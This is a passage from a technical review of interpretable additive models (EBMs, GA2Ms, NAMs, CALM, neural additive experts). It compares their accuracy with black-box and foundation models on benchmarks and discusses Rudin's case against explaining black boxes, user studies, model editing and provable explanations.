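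Tensor Separation Learning and the EBM were each the most accurate interpretable model on five of 27 regression datasets. An older method that also uses products was the most accurate on 13. Liu and Hiabu recommend EBMs for problems that are largely additive. The advantage of products was especially large on a dataset about social mobility, where Tensor Separation Learning had an error of 9.5 and the EBM had an error of 20.2. But the outcome in that dataset is known to be additive on a logarithmic scale, and the comparison used the original scale. An additive model with a logarithmic link might have done just as well. Such a model couldn't have represented the simulated example, because two of its three factors change sign and negative values have no real logarithm.

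## When do additive models predict worse than black boxes, and do pairwise terms close the gap?

An additive model predicts worse than a black box when the outcome depends on interactions that the black box can learn. The gap varies widely between datasets, and pairwise terms typically close about two thirds of it.

Ferrere and colleagues trained four kinds of model on six datasets. They scored the models by R² for numerical outcomes and by the share of correct predictions for classification.

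| Dataset | NAM | EBM with ten pairs | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical grid | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| California house prices | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Bicycle rentals | – | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Superconductors | – | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Census income | – | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On the electrical grid data, the NAM falls 0.12 short of a perfect score, the EBM 0.06 and the neural network 0.02. The EBM does slightly better than the boosted trees, so the size of the gap also depends on the choice of black box. On the California data, the EBM is within 0.01 of the best black box, while the NAM is 0.08 below it.

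These comparisons are rough because Ferrere and colleagues used fixed settings for every model and didn't tune them for each dataset. The diabetes test set had only about 154 patients, so the whole range from 0.73 to 0.76 is a difference of about five patients. The table also can't show how much the pairwise terms contributed, because a NAM and an EBM also differ in other ways.

### The same model with and without pairs

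*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* trains EBMs with and without pairwise terms on 24 datasets to isolate what those terms contribute. It also proposes CALM, a model in which a feature can have different curves under different conditions, such as working days and days off. The table covers eight of the datasets. The first five rows show root mean squared error (lower is better), and the last three show accuracy.

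| Dataset | NAM | EBM without pairs | CALM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 102.0 | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.80 | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Parkinson's motor score | 6.11 | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| California house prices | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Skill of video-game players | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
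| Customer churn | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Census income | 0.851 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| COMPAS | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.664 |

XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, beat the plain EBM on 12 of the 14 regression datasets and 5 of the 10 classification datasets, though one of the regression wins was within the normal variation between test folds. Adding pairs improved the plain EBM on 12 regression and 4 classification datasets, and CALM did better than the plain EBM on 8 and 3. On the median dataset, pairs closed about two thirds of the gap to XGBoost in both regression and classification. They closed a quarter of the gap for wine quality and all of it for customer churn. With pairs, the EBM still lost clearly to XGBoost on 9 regression and 2 classification datasets.

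Gaps may be rarer in classification partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. With a 50% cutoff, an interaction that raises a predicted risk from 20% to 30% doesn't change the predicted class, so a model can miss it without losing accuracy.

A poorly trained additive model can make additivity seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. NAMs and plain EBMs are both sums of one-feature curves, yet the NAM's error on the Parkinson's data was 49% higher after only ten passes through the training data. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) reports nearly the same error for the two models on house prices, 0.572 for the NAM and 0.559 for the EBM. XGBoost also ran with fixed settings, so tuning might have increased some of its leads and reversed some of its losses, such as the one on COMPAS.

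### Larger benchmarks

Recent benchmarks don't support a general rule that additive models predict as well as black boxes, although *GAM(e) changer* (2022) presented them as a match. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods on 51 datasets with Elo scores, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. After tuning and ensembling, the EBM scored 1292, compared with 1446 for XGBoost and 1532 for LightGBM, another program for boosted trees. These ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and LightGBM would beat it on about 80%.

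A method can win often by small margins. In *TabArena*, the best method's error on each dataset was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. Very roughly, LightGBM's errors were therefore 7% lower than the EBM's. The EBM is also far from the bottom of the table. With default settings it had a rating of 1202, compared with 1000 for a default random forest, which is set by definition.

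The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models. These are large networks already trained on a huge number of tables, usually artificial ones. They take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the remaining rows without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports *TabArena* Elo ratings of 1626 for the foundation model TabPFN-3 and 1676 for its own model, which ranked only 11th of 99 methods. Elo ratings depend on which methods take part, so these can't be compared directly with the EBM's 2025 rating, but the gap between the EBM and the best methods has probably grown.

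Among interpretable models, EBMs remain a strong choice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, the leading methods were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data.

### Why the gap is sometimes absent

If the features are independent, the expected squared errors of the two kinds of model split as follows:

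additive model: noise + variance of the real interactions + its estimation error

black box: noise + its estimation error

The noise is the part of the outcome that no function of the features can predict, and the estimation error comes from limited data and imperfect training. A black box is more flexible, so its estimation error is usually larger than the additive model's. The additive model predicts worse only if the variance of the real interactions exceeds the difference between the two estimation errors.

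A black box gains little over an additive model when the outcome is nearly additive. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, predicted which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. The EBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.843, and the foundation model TabICL had 0.844. Logistic regression, which fits a straight line for each feature, reached 0.8405. The models trained on about 265,000 people, so a lack of data can't explain the tie. The survey answers seem to contain hardly any interactions that improve prediction.

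In that study, the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Every model's AUC was about 0.05 higher when the data included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which can be consequences of a heart attack. This increase was more than ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. Including such features can make every model look excellent without showing which one would be better at screening.

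Noise also makes the gap harder to see. Suppose the predictable part of an outcome has a variance of 1, of which interactions account for 0.1. Without noise, the best possible black box has an R² of 1 and the best possible additive model has 0.9. If noise adds a variance of 9, the scores fall to 0.10 and 0.09. The black box's advantage in squared error is still 0.1, but the interactions are much harder to learn from the same number of rows.

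On small datasets, finding no gap may only mean that the test was too weak to detect one. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) compared XGBoost with an EBM that had no pairwise terms on six classification datasets, averaging the results over 1,000 random splits of each.

| Dataset | EBM without pairs (AUC) | XGBoost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.991 | 0.992 |
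| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Census income | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.807 | 0.821 |

XGBoost led on all six datasets. On the diabetes data, where Ferrere and colleagues' EBM had scored higher, XGBoost's AUC was 0.011 higher. AUC on these data typically varies by about 0.02 between splits, so a single split can easily hide or reverse a difference of that size. The largest gap was on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 applicants.

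On some small datasets, though, the additive structure seems to help. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models by their errors on a collection of small regression datasets. An EBM with four interactions had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 but behind TabPFN, a foundation model, at 1.6. The formula for the two errors suggests that the EBM does well because ruling out most interactions reduces its estimation error. TabPFN has already learned from other tables which patterns are plausible, so it can reduce estimation error without giving up interactions.

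### What pairs can't do

A GA2M can miss an interaction between two features because that pair was never selected. A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs. The superconductor data have 81 features, which give 3,240 possible pairs and 85,320 possible triples. Ferrere and colleagues' EBM used ten of the pairs.

Xiong and colleagues' results on predicting the year of a song may be an example. The mean squared error was 85.8 for an EBM without pairs, 83.2 for one with pairs and 78.5 for XGBoost. A neural basis model with pairwise terms reached 79.0. Pairwise terms can therefore provide nearly all of XGBoost's improvement over the EBM without pairs, but the pairs in the EBM provided only about a third of it.

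EBMs choose their pairs greedily with FAST, which tests each pair on the residuals with only one cut per feature, so it can underrate a complicated pattern. Suppose two features each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and the residual is +1 if their sum is even and −1 if it is odd, which makes a four-by-four checkerboard. A full table for the pair would remove all of the squared error, but the best pair of cuts removes only a ninth of it. FAST could therefore rank a much weaker interaction higher if it had a simpler shape.

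Ranking each pair separately also doesn't account for overlap between pairs. If two pairs explain the same residuals, both can rank near the top, although the second adds almost nothing once the first is in the model.

Some interactions among three or more features produce no pairwise effects. For example, suppose three independent binary features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. With any two features fixed, the output still depends entirely on the third, so it averages ½. All three main effects and all three pairwise terms are therefore flat. A GA2M with every possible pair would predict ½ for every case and have an R² of zero, and no test limited to pairs of features could detect the interaction.

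Pairwise terms partly capture less extreme three-way interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design* includes a simulation in which the curve for x₃ takes one of four shapes, depending on the signs of x₁ and x₂. A plain EBM reached an R² of 0.48, and adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.71. CALM, which can give x₃ a separate curve for each combination of signs, reached 0.99.

An accurate pairwise model can also have too many heat maps for a reader to take in. The EBMs with pairs in that paper had 14 or 15 pairs on average, and NODE-GA2M, a pairwise model built from differentiable trees, had about 90. In the bicycle-rental model, the hour of the day appeared in seven heat maps as well as its own curve. Moving the hour from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day lowered the predicted rentals by 257 to 430 in most cases, depending on the other features. To find the figure for a particular day, a reader has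 to add up the changes from all eight plots.

### Conditional curves

CALM, short for conditionally additive local model, replaces heat maps with extra curves. It works in three steps:

1. Train a black box, by default XGBoost, to learn the interactions in the data.
2. For each feature whose effect varies a lot between rows, grow a small decision tree on the other features that divides the rows into regions where the effect varies less. Keep only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black box.
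3. Fit one curve per region by boosting, using the true outcomes instead of the black box's predictions.

Methods such as GADGET search for similar regions to explain a black box that has already been trained, but CALM uses its curves to make the predictions. Each feature also has its own tree, so one feature can have separate curves for working days and days off while another keeps a single curve. In the bicycle model, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

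With trees of depth two, which allow up to four curves per feature, CALM closed 37% of the gap between the plain EBM and XGBoost on the median regression dataset and 31% in classification. This is about half of what pairs achieved, but CALM added only about eight curves to the model, while the EBM with pairs added 14 or 15 heat maps. Deeper trees close more of the gap. On the bicycle data, the error fell from 62.4 at depth two to 52.5 at depth four, below the 54.8 of the EBM with pairs. But a feature can have up to 16 curves at that depth, which removes much of CALM's advantage for the reader.

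CALM handles smooth interactions less well than abrupt ones because it has to approximate the smooth ones with a few regions. It predicted worse than the EBM with pairs on 8 of the 14 regression datasets. It predicted the Parkinson's motor score better, with an error of 2.12 against the EBM's 2.57, perhaps because a tree of depth two can represent interactions among three features.

The curves can also mislead at the boundaries between regions. In the bicycle model, temperature and year each have one curve for hours up to 6 and another from 7 onwards. Changing the hour from 6 to 7 switches both curves, and this adds between 36 and 334 rentals that don't appear in the hour's own curve. CALM's plots mark such hidden jumps with a dotted line and an arrow showing their direction, so a reader can tell whether the prediction rises, but often not by how much.

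CALM's greedy search can also miss useful splits. In the example where the output is 1 when an odd number of three features are 1, splitting on x₂ alone doesn't make the effect of x₁ more uniform, because that effect still depends on x₃. CALM would therefore reject the split and remain a plain additive model, even though two levels of splits would fit the output exactly.

A small user study suggests that the curves are easier to read than heat maps. Twenty-five people answered questions about the effect of the hour and got 54% right with CALM and 34% right with a GA2M. The study didn't vary which model people saw first, so practice may account for part of the difference.

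### Several experts per feature

Xiong and colleagues propose neural additive experts (NAEs), which give each feature several small networks, called experts, instead of one. Each expert produces its own curve for the feature. A gate takes all the features as input and sets the weight of each expert. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the contributions add up to the prediction, as in a NAM.

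For example, suppose the target is x₁x₂, with x₂ between −1 and 1. Two experts for x₁ could output 2x₁ and −2x₁. When x₂ is 1, the gate gives them weights of 75% and 25%, so the contribution is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₁ = x₁. When x₂ is −1, the weights reverse and the contribution is −x₁. When x₂ is 0, the weights are equal and the outputs cancel. Xiong and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with enough experts, an NAE can approximate any GA2M as closely as one likes.

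A penalty controls how far the model may depart from additivity. During training, an NAE minimizes

prediction error + λ · (average squared distance between each expert's output and the mean output of the feature's experts)

When λ is zero, the experts for each feature can differ freely. As λ grows, they become more alike, and in the limit they are identical and the model is an ordinary additive one. The user can therefore set λ to control how close to additive the model is. Xiong and colleagues measure this closeness as the share of the variance in each feature's contribution that a single curve can explain, averaged over features. A purely additive model scores 1.

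| Model | House prices (RMSE) | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Income (AUC) | Year of a song (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.572 | 0.834 | 0.910 | 85.3 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.559 | 0.835 | 0.927 | 85.8 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.492 | 0.848 | 0.928 | 83.2 |
| NAE | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 78.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.928 | 78.5 |

On the house price and song data, the additive models predicted much worse than XGBoost, but the NAE nearly matched it. On the income data, XGBoost was hardly better than a plain EBM.

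Xiong and colleagues count the NAE among the models that can be explained with one component per feature. This is generous, because an NAE shows a band between the highest and lowest expert for each feature instead of a curve, and a reader can't tell from the band where a particular case will fall. The position depends on the gate, which combines all the features and doesn't follow a simple rule like "on working days". The band can also be wider than the range of actual contributions. In the product example it runs from −2x₁ to 2x₁, although the actual contribution stays between −x₁ and x₁.

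How the model divides the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is also arbitrary. The experts for x₂ could have produced the same product with x₁ controlling their gate, and the model would then have attributed the whole interaction to x₂. A stronger penalty reduces these problems, but only by removing the flexibility that made the model accurate.

### Letting a foundation model choose the interactions

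Jia and colleagues keep the EBM but change how its interactions are selected. Their method, TabDistill, first fits TabPFN to the dataset. For each row, it masks different combinations of features, observes how TabPFN's prediction changes, and identifies the few combinations that best account for the changes. It then counts how often each combination appears across rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, which learns their effects from the data. The combinations can include up to three features, so unlike FAST, TabDistill could in principle find a three-way exclusive-or if TabPFN has learned it.

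The TabDistill experiments used 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features, and allowed the EBM one to eight interactions. Among nine selection methods, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 in regression and 3.1 in classification, while FAST had 4.6 and 3.8. The choice of interactions mattered most when the EBM could include only a few. Average ranks don't show how much the errors fell, so the improvement on a typical dataset could be small.

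TabDistill's choices were also more stable than FAST's in most of the tests. When Jia and colleagues selected eight interactions using 300 samples instead of 500, 88% of TabDistill's choices stayed the same, compared with 59% of FAST's. With only 100 samples, the shares that stayed the same were lower for TabDistill and similar for both methods, at 60% and 58%.

The finished model is still an EBM, and TabPFN plays no part in its predictions. But a term for three features doesn't fit on one heat map, so a reader needs a separate map for each range of the third feature. The selection is also much slower than FAST because it has to query TabPFN repeatedly for every row. It can only find interactions that TabPFN has picked up. Di Cecco's experiments with neural networks also suggest caution, since the networks' largest interactions were often not the most useful for prediction. TabDistill selects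 interactions by how often they appear rather than by their size, and the better ranks suggest that this works on small tables. The test did not include wide tables, where the number of possible pairs causes the most trouble.

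## When is it better to train an additive model than to explain a black box?

Pairwise terms and conditional curves don't always close the accuracy gap, so an organisation may have to choose between a readable model and a more accurate one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this choice rarely arises in areas such as bail or medical treatment, because accuracy seldom requires a black box. Rudin also argues that every explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself and make the black box unnecessary. If both claims hold, anyone who explains a black box accepts a partly wrong account, usually without gaining accuracy.

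### Must every explanation be partly wrong?

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and so is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell when it is wrong has no reason to ever trust it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that some critics go further and call such explanations mere rationalisations of the black box's outputs.

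The premise is correct when the explanation is meant to be an interpretable replacement for the black box. If a black box's main effects reproduced it exactly, the black box would be additive, and one could use the curves instead. But a partial dependence curve that is meant only to show an average prediction can do so correctly while leaving out the interactions. Rudin partly allows for this by proposing to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The objection to them is then that they are incomplete.

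Users of a decomposition can also measure how incomplete it is for each case, and so identify the unreliable tenth, by subtracting its output from the black box's. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose score is above zero. For one applicant, the constant and the curves add up to +0.3, but the black box's score is −0.4. The residual is −0.7, so the lender knows that interactions turned an approval into a refusal and that the curves don't explain it. For another applicant, the constant and the curves add up to +0.9 and the black box's score is +0.8, so the curves explain the approval well.

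The refused applicant still has no reason for the refusal, because the residual doesn't show which features interacted. Even when the residual is small, the curves may attribute an effect to the wrong feature. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, the proprietary risk score for criminal defendants. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could have had a weight in the linear model even if COMPAS never used it. Someone with access to COMPAS could test this by changing only the entry for race and checking whether the score changed, but outsiders didn't have that access.

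An owner may also want to hide what a model does. Tan and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Slack and colleagues built biased classifiers whose explanations looked unbiased. This works because some explainers test a model on artificial rows, which a classifier can detect and treat differently. An owner can't hide an additive model's behaviour this way if they disclose all its terms and the features are meaningful.

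### Does accuracy require a black box?

Rudin's claim is about tabular data with meaningful features, where complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

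The benchmarks support this premise better for classification than for regression. Boosted trees clearly beat an EBM with pairs on most of the regression datasets in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*. These results show that an additive model isn't always accurate enough, but they don't refute Rudin, whose interpretable models also include rule lists and small trees, which can represent interactions.

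*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that an analyst can often choose from many almost equally good models. But the analyst still has to check whether any of them is additive for a given dataset. If the outcome is an exclusive-or of two features, for example, none of the good models is additive.

Using the less accurate model also has a drawback that fidelity doesn't measure. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes between understanding a model and understanding the phenomenon it predicts. An additive model's curves describe the model exactly but can mislead about the phenomenon. If the outcome is x₁x₂ and x₃ usually equals that product, as in the earlier three-feature example, an additive model learns a curve for x₃ even though the outcome doesn't depend on x₃. If a black box learned the product, decomposing it with pairwise terms would show the interaction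 between x₁ and x₂.

But when Tan and colleagues simulated a purely additive outcome, the additive model's curves were far more accurate than those recovered from a neural network. Oh's defence applies only to scientific uses, where the black box approximates the phenomenon well and researchers then test what the explanation suggests. A bank that has to justify an individual refusal can't treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test later.

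### How well do people read the curves?

Tan and colleagues tested whether people can use additive curves. They distilled one neural network for bicycle rentals into several kinds of explanation. The 50 participants were either doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course, and each answered questions about one explanation. The first 24 saw either five additive curves or a decision tree of depth four that used the same five features. The next 14 saw a two-feature version of one of these, and the last 12 saw either a two-feature linear model or a set of five rules.

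| | Five curves | Depth-four tree | Two curves | Depth-two tree | Linear model | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Calculated a change in the prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
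| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| Error of the explanation (RMSE) | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.47 |

The five curves did better than the depth-four tree on every task. An error in the data made demand seem low in spring and high in winter. This is easy to spot on a curve for the season, whereas a tree spreads the effect of the season over several branches.

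Small trees and linear models were better than additive curves for calculating how the prediction changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees. With a small tree, the reader follows two paths and compares the results, whereas a curve requires reading two heights off a graph. But the small trees and linear models left out more. Everyone who saw the linear model described demand as simply rising with the hour. A tree as faithful as the full set of additive curves needed a depth of six and 64 leaves, and was hard to read even on a large page.

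The groups were small. The percentages suggest about 12 people in each of the first two, so 33% against 8% is probably four people against one. If the two explanations were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large in about one study in three, but it would produce the gap in ranking all five features in fewer than one study in 25. The clearest result favours the small tree. All of the roughly seven people who saw it calculated the change correctly, compared with one of the seven who saw two curves, and chance would produce this gap in about one study in 200.

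A larger experiment tested whether seeing the curves makes people more willing to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus of up to £5. All of them could use an additive model with six features and an average error of about 80 bicycles, and about half saw its curves. One group had to take the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, a second could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and a third could change them freely.

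Seeing the curves slightly raised the share of people who chose the model, but the increase was not statistically significant. Letting people adjust the predictions raised the share significantly. Only 180 people had to make the choice, so the curves may still have a small benefit. Wider use isn't always desirable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that explanations optimised to please people can be plausible but misleading. For an auditor looking for faults, the curves would be a success if they led people to reject a bad model.

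These experiments don't settle whether to train an additive model or decompose a black box, because none compared the two. Tan and colleagues compared different explanations of the same network, and Bohlen and colleagues showed or hid the curves of the same additive model. The user study of CALM compared two models that are both readable by design. A curve looks the same to a reader whether it comes from an additive model or is recovered from a black box, so any reason to prefer the additive model's curves has to come from what one can do with them besides read them.

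### Finding a wrong effect and repairing it

The best-known case of a wrong effect comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying, so that doctors could treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) retells it. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but a separate method learned readable rules, one of which predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered the risk for patients with asthma.

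The researchers decided not to use the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the data, it also learned the asthma effect, but as a visible term that doctors could question and change. Test accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same special care.

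A main effect recovered from a black box would probably have revealed the asthma pattern as well. Changing the asthma entry in every row and averaging a network's predictions takes little work. Rudin similarly concedes that even an explained black box would have exposed the fault in a network for reading X-rays. That network relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine.

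Repairing the fault is much easier in an additive model, because one can change the asthma term after training and leave every other term as it is. Leaving out the asthma column and retraining doesn't reliably help, since other features, such as chronic lung disease, can take over part of its effect. In a black box, one can subtract the recovered main effect, but the interactions remain. In the two-coin model used earlier, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 or 6 to the prediction, depending on x₂. Subtracting the main effect of 4 leaves −2 or +2, so x₁ still affects the prediction for either value of x₂. The alternative is to retrain the black box with a constraint, for example that the predicted risk may never fall as a certain feature rises.

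*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* tests such editing on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The task is to predict where the ground slid sideways. Shallow groundwater makes sliding more likely, but the EBM's curve lowered the risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and only two of them had slid. The researchers repaired the model as follows:

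1. Mark the parts of the curve that agree with physics, and fit a smooth S-shaped curve through them that only rises or only falls.
2. Replace the EBM's curve with the fitted one. For distance to the nearest river, where this fitted badly, draw a step by hand.
3. For each pairwise table that involves two edited features, add the two new curves and rescale the sum to the table's original range.
4. Replace the cells of the table that differ from this sum by more than 40% of that range.

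The edits lowered the test accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75 and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, compared with an AUC of 0.92 for XGBoost. Most of the drop in accuracy came from false alarms, which rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites. At one strongly shaken site 90 metres from a river, the joint contribution of distance and shaking changed from −3.7 to +3.2. This change agrees with physics, but the site hadn't slid, and the edited model wrongly predicted that it had.

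The test can't show whether the edited model is better. The test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, so they contain the same accidental patterns, and an edit that removes such a pattern will look like a loss of accuracy. Data from another earthquake would be a fairer test. The method may also have lost accuracy unnecessarily. It fills the affected cells of the pairwise tables with a rescaled sum of two curves already in the model, so those cells count the same main effects twice.

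SHAP plots showed the same kind of flaw in the random forest and XGBoost models, where stronger shaking often lowered the predicted risk. Post-hoc analysis could therefore reveal the flaw in these black boxes but not correct it.

### Explanations with a guarantee

Additive structure also makes some exact guarantees quick to compute. One example is a sufficient explanation, a set of features whose values fix the predicted class however the other features vary within a given range. The smallest such set is the most informative. Finding it in a general neural network can take exponentially many checks in the number of features, and each check is itself a hard problem.

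Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that finding the smallest sufficient set of features, whose values guarantee the decision however the others vary within their allowed ranges, is far easier in a NAM. Suppose an applicant scores 1.0 above the approval threshold, and five features could each lower the score by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 within their allowed ranges. In an additive model these drops add up. The first three total 0.9, so those features can vary together without changing the decision. Letting a fourth vary would bring the total to at least 1.8, which is enough to change it. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the other two features.

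The usual method for general networks frees features one at a time in some order. If it freed the feature with the 0.9 drop first, it couldn't free any others and would return four features instead of two.

The lowest point of a small network's curve isn't known exactly, so Bassan and colleagues use a verifier, a program that can prove a network's output stays above a given value over a whole range. They narrow the bounds on each feature's drop until they can sort the features, then use a binary search to find how many can vary. The table compares the average results with those of the one-at-a-time method, which processed features either in a fixed order or in order of how sensitive the prediction is to them.

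| Dataset | Features, new method | Features, fixed order | Features, by sensitivity | Seconds, new method | Seconds, fixed order | Seconds, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 36 | 635 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 133 | 474 | 408 |
| FICO home-equity loans | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 146 | 250 |

The new method was slower on the home-equity data, but its sets are provably the smallest possible.

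The same experiments show that reading curves from plots can be unreliable. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve, the search took only 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. Even when a model is additive, a plot can miss a narrow dip between two points. An EBM without pairs avoids this problem because each curve is a table, so its lowest value in any range is the smallest entry in that range.

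Interactions remove much of the advantage. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that the problem can again be as hard as for a general network, even if every term is limited to some fixed number of features. One of their two workarounds applies when the interactions link the features only into small separate groups. One can then merge all the terms within a group into one and find how far the merged term could lower the score for each choice of which features in the group may vary. Because these drops add up across groups, a search over the individual features can still find the smallest set. On all nine datasets, such models gave smaller sets than the one-at-a-time method. For home-equity loans, the sets contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% or more, but each took about 12 minutes to compute.

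A stricter alternative is to add up the worst case of each term separately. Suppose changing x₂ moves one term from −2 to 3 and another from 3 to −2. The total is always 1, but the strict test adds the two worst values and gets −4. It therefore rejects some sufficient sets, and the sets it found were the smallest on only four of the nine datasets.

These guarantees apply only to the model's behavior. A proof that asthma and age determine a patient's predicted class remains valid even if the asthma term is wrong and makes the prediction dangerous.

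### Choosing a model for one dataset

An analyst can combine these considerations in a test on the dataset at hand.

1. **Fit three models.** Train an additive model, an additive model with pairs, and a black box on the same rows, with similar effort spent on tuning each.
2. **Compare their test accuracy over repeated splits.** Decide beforehand how large a difference would matter in use. If the plain additive model is within that margin, use it. If only the version with pairs is, use that, provided that people can read all its heat maps. If neither is, the black box stays in the running.
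3. **Decompose the black box.** Use the same output scale as the additive models and measure fidelity on new rows. Run the decomposition on the plain additive model too. It has no interactions, so any share that the decomposition leaves unexplained there is the method's own error.
4. **Compare the unexplained share with the accuracy gap.** The table below gives the likely meaning of each combination.
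5. **Compare the curves.** Centre them over the same rows, and refit both models on resampled data to see how much each curve varies by chance. If the curves agree within that variation, the choice of model hardly affects what one learns about the feature. If they differ for strongly correlated features, neither curve is reliable without outside knowledge. If they differ for a feature that interacts, draw separate curves for separate regions.

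| | The black box is clearly more accurate | No clear difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Main effects explain nearly all of the black box** | The additive model is probably badly fitted. Retrain it, or distil the black box into a new one. | Use the additive model. |
| **Main effects leave a large share unexplained** | The interactions are real. Add pairs or conditional curves, or keep the black box. | The interactions don't visibly improve prediction. Use the additive model, unless the test set is too small to show a gap. |

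One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Step 2 alone would meet this requirement. A stricter proposal would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

If the black box is still clearly more accurate, the choice depends on what the model is for. A hospital or lender that must give reasons for individual decisions, correct known faults or prove that a decision is stable has good reason to accept a less accurate additive model. How much accuracy it can give up depends on how serious the extra errors are, since a clear explanation of a mistake doesn't help the patient who was misjudged. A company that forecasts bicycle demand risks little by using a black box, and can check the recovered curves for absurd effects.

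An auditor of a model already in use has to decompose that model, because an additive model trained on the same data would describe different behaviour. A scientist can both train an additive model and decompose a black box. If the two methods give similar curves for an effect, the effect is less likely to be an artifact of one algorithm. If the curves differ, the scientist can use the residual and the pairwise terms to choose which interaction to test next.
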